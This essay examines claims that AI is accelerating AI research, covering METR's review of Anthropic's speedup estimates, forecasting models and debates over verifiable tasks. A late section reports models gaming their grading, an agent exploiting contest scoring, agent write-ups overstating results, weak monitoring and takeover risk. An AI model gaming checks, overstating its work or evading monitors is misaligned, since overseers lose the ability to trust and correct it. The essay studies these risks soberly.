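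Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap. McCandlish also calls the information commercially sensitive, so safety wasn't the only reason for removing it. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

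METR also acknowledges that it may have overestimated the acceleration. Chan and Huamani report two of its reasons in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speedup may apply only to tasks that a program or a model can grade, and Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make recent progress look faster. The estimate could instead be too low if automation is still speeding up.

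Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress caused by AI. In August, the company said in a public report that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of that report that the speedup exceeded two, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

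On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the exact date Anthropic crossed the threshold means little.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. METR (2026) had already criticized the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and framing.

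Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless argues that a speedup of roughly this size would be needed to double overall progress. The argument starts from the idea that a model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add up. Suppose better algorithms account for a share s of normal progress. If AI makes algorithms improve m times as fast while training compute grows as before, then:

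overall speedup = s × m + (1 − s)

For an overall speedup of two, m must be 1 + 1/s, which is 3 if algorithms account for half of normal progress and 2.5 if they account for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model gives labor and experiment compute equal weight:

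rate of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

With the same compute, labor has to grow by a factor of m², or 4 to 9. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

The result depends heavily on the weights. If m is 2.5, equal weights imply that labor must be 6.25 times as productive. If labor had a weight of three-quarters, it would only have to be 3.4 times as productive. The match with the staff polls is weak confirmation because the model uses assumed weights and METR doesn't trust the polls.

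If a tenfold speedup is real, AI must be helping to direct the research as well as write the code. Suppose programming takes half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else. Even instant programming could then only double the researcher's output, a limit known as Amdahl's law. To get 10 times as much done, a researcher would need AI to speed up at least 90% of the work, including much of the planning and interpretation. METR's Thomas Kwa uses a related argument to interpret the growth in Anthropic's code.

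The essay on AGI timelines describes a slow scenario in which AI only doubles researchers' speed, gains remain limited to tasks with clear answers, and the world in 2035 is not drastically different. Under Cotra's model, METR's result implies that researchers would speed up by much more than a factor of two. But AECI mainly covers tasks with clear answers, so it can't rule out that gains will remain limited to those tasks.

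### Search with selection

An agent doesn't have to be right often to be useful in research. It can make many attempts and keep the ones that pass a check, a strategy called search with selection. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent with a 2% success rate has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98^200) of succeeding at least once in 200 independent attempts.

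The team still has to recognize the success. Suppose the verifier passes every sound attempt but also a share f of the unsound ones. The share of accepted attempts that are sound is:

p / (p + f × (1 − p))

Of the 200 attempts, about four will be sound and 196 unsound. If the verifier passes 5% of the unsound ones, it accepts about 10 of them, so only about 29% of the accepted attempts are sound. More attempts wouldn't raise that share, because the numbers of sound and unsound attempts accepted would grow in proportion.

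A better check would raise the share of accepted ideas that are sound. Suppose the team searching for a new training method reruns the 14 or so accepted ideas with new random seeds and at a larger scale. If this second check also passes every sound idea and 5% of the others, that share rises to about 89%. But the two checks must make different mistakes. If the evaluation code accidentally includes test data in training, bad ideas that passed the first check because of this error will pass again when rerun with the same code.

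The attempts may not be independent either. If the 2% is an average of a 20% chance on one problem in 10 and no chance on the rest, 200 attempts per problem would solve almost all of the problems in that tenth and none of the others.

Search with selection is a strong argument for letting agents choose experiments when the team has a strict verifier that is practical to run. It doesn't show that agents can choose the question or design the verifier, which are also part of directing research.

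### Mathematics and Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, used to doubt that current models were close to replacing those researchers. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points out that AI companies were training models on specific office skills, such as making slides. A company wouldn't need to do this if it was about to automate its best researchers, because a system that capable could learn to make slides on the job. The essay also considers the reply that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

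In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

Finding a hard mathematical proof takes many decisions about what to try next, with no score to show whether the search is getting closer. The proof of the local smoothing conjecture is therefore evidence that models can steer long and difficult work. But a proof checker rejects a faulty argument with very little computation, while a training experiment can take days and give a noisy result. Models also had trouble with noisy scores in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, even though the models used their computing time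 more efficiently than experts did.

The evidence from mathematics applies best to the parts of AI research where results can be scored reliably. Patel's forecast for every field needs further evidence, because many experts work on problems whose answers nobody can check quickly.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations adapt than on capability.

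The rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study, which Kapoor worked on, fit this view. The best reply to it comes from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

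A rise this large in 13 months is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only on tasks a program can grade. The gap between those tasks and others may still be growing, since performance on gradable tasks may have risen even faster. In a freelance project, the client has already decided what to make, so the index tests whether agents can complete varied work to a professional standard, but not whether they can choose a worthwhile research question.

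An AI company can adopt its own tools much faster than a hospital or a government can. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay AI's effects on the economy but might not slow AI research.

### Ruthenis's argument that people supply the direction

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) makes the more fundamental objection that language models seem intelligent because their users do the most important part of the work. A person asks for ideas, ignores the bad ones, reads a sensible meaning into a vague one and asks the model to continue. Picking one idea out of eight takes only three bits of information, but the whole result depends on it. Ruthenis argues that a model working alone would pick the good idea no more often than chance.

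Ruthenis also argues that models solve problems close to those in their training data and lose track of the goal when a task takes them far from familiar patterns. Ruthenis therefore expects them to become very useful tools but not to lead to general intelligence. These predictions were published in March 2025, so some can now be compared with the evidence.

| Prediction | Evidence by late 2026 |
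|---|---|
| Models left alone pick good ideas no more often than chance | Wrong on current evidence. Agents did better than chance at picking the best of their own ideas in Kanke's test, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat experts at choosing experiments for a fixed score |
| Gains from reinforcement learning won't spread far beyond tasks that are easy to verify | Doubtful. Remote Labor Index scores have risen sharply, but agents still do poorly on open research questions |
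| Models will raise productivity mostly as tools | Right so far at Anthropic, where AI mainly assists researchers |
| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics. In Epoch AI's test, though, agents' write-ups did overstate their new training methods |
| There will be no broadly capable agents or autonomous engineers with 10 times normal output by the 2030s | Too early to judge |

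The mathematical results counter one of Ruthenis's strongest points. Ruthenis objected that scientists in an earlier case of supposed AI discovery had chosen a problem they knew was ready to be solved, then picked the right hypothesis from the model's list. People also chose the problems for OpenAI's models, but the local smoothing conjecture had been open since 1991, so nobody could have known it was ready to be solved. Lean checked the proof, so the verdict didn't depend on a sympathetic reader.

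Ruthenis explicitly said that if AI solved mathematics, the rest of the predictions might no longer hold. AI hasn't solved all of mathematics. P versus NP, for example, was still open in late November, according to a Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems. But AI has exceeded Ruthenis's expectations by enough to make the other predictions less credible.

A narrower version of the argument about direction still gives reason to doubt that models can direct most AI research today. People still choose most of the questions and build most of the verifiers, and agents did worst in the studies where they had to decide whether an idea was worth pursuing.

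It is a weaker reason to think that general intelligence is far away. Ruthenis expects someone to find a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s. Even if language models remain tools, they could bring that discovery forward by making researchers much faster.

### Erdil's longer forecast

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait than Patel does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), which Patel published, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves itself at a growing rate. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

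The best reply is that the feedback loop seems to have started. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Recent forecasts have also been too low. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

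None of this refutes Erdil. METR isn't confident in its finding about bottlenecks, because its view of them changed several times during the assessment. One doubling of the rate of progress also doesn't show that the next will come sooner. If each further improvement is harder to find, progress could settle at twice the old rate instead of accelerating.

Erdil and Patel are also forecasting different events. Matching the best experts is easier than full automation, so they disagree less than the gap between 2030 and 2040 suggests. A 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is high enough to justify preparing for one.

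### Models that game their grading

If models come to direct AI research, a model that has learned to game its grading might help build its successor. This safety concern becomes more serious as models become more capable.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke about this danger at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the difference.

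Search with selection could carry this over to the next generation of models. In the example with 200 attempts, about 71% of the accepted attempts were unsound. If a company trained its next model on them, most of the examples would reward work that only looked right. Many of these errors could be unintentional. But a model that could predict what the verifier accepts might get 20% of its unsound attempts through instead of 5%, which would lower the sound share of accepted attempts from 29% to about 9%. If the model also helped write the next verifier, the problem could become harder to notice.

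Agents already exploit the scoring in some tests, as Claude Fable 5 did in the image-classifier contest. To take over, a model would also have to pursue its own ends outside the test and get past the people and programs that try to stop it. Cheating in a speed contest is poor evidence that a model would do either.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses this larger danger, called misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It argues that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely, and that monitoring, restricted environments and reviews of code changes would probably prevent catastrophic harm from milder forms. One limitation it lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

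Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that aren't in the public version made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

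The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

This reason for calling the risk low won't last if capabilities keep growing quickly. METR's two assessments therefore support part of Christiano's argument, although neither concludes that the risk of takeover within three years is high. More capable models could also help by finding flaws in verifiers and in each other's work. People would still need a way to check this safety research, or a model could game it too.

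### Delegating only what can be checked

A team can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving agents only work it can check. For example, in a search for a better training method, people would choose the question, define what counts as equal training and protect the evaluation code. Agents could then propose and run as many variants as the budget allowed, and the team would accept a method only after it passed a second, independent test.

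This position doesn't depend on whether language models lead to general intelligence. It relies on them for search, where they are strong, and keeps people in charge of the decisions that agents have handled worst. It also lets agents take over more of the work whenever someone builds a better verifier.

The main objection to leaving unchecked decisions to people is that it limits speed. Suppose agents can take over 80% of the work and do it 10 times as fast, while people do the other 20% at their old pace. The whole project would then go 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10), or about 3.6, times as fast. Even if the agents' share took no time, the project would go only five times as fast. A competitor that also delegated the unchecked decisions could move faster, at least until one of those decisions turned out to be wrong.

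People can also use AI to speed up their 20%, by asking for objections, alternatives or a summary of earlier results, and still make the decisions themselves. Anthropic's researchers described their own work to METR in similar terms. The risk is that people start approving the model's suggestions without examining them, as many reviewers at the company in He and colleagues' study approved changes without a comment. The team would then be delegating work it doesn't check, even though a person is still nominally making every decision.
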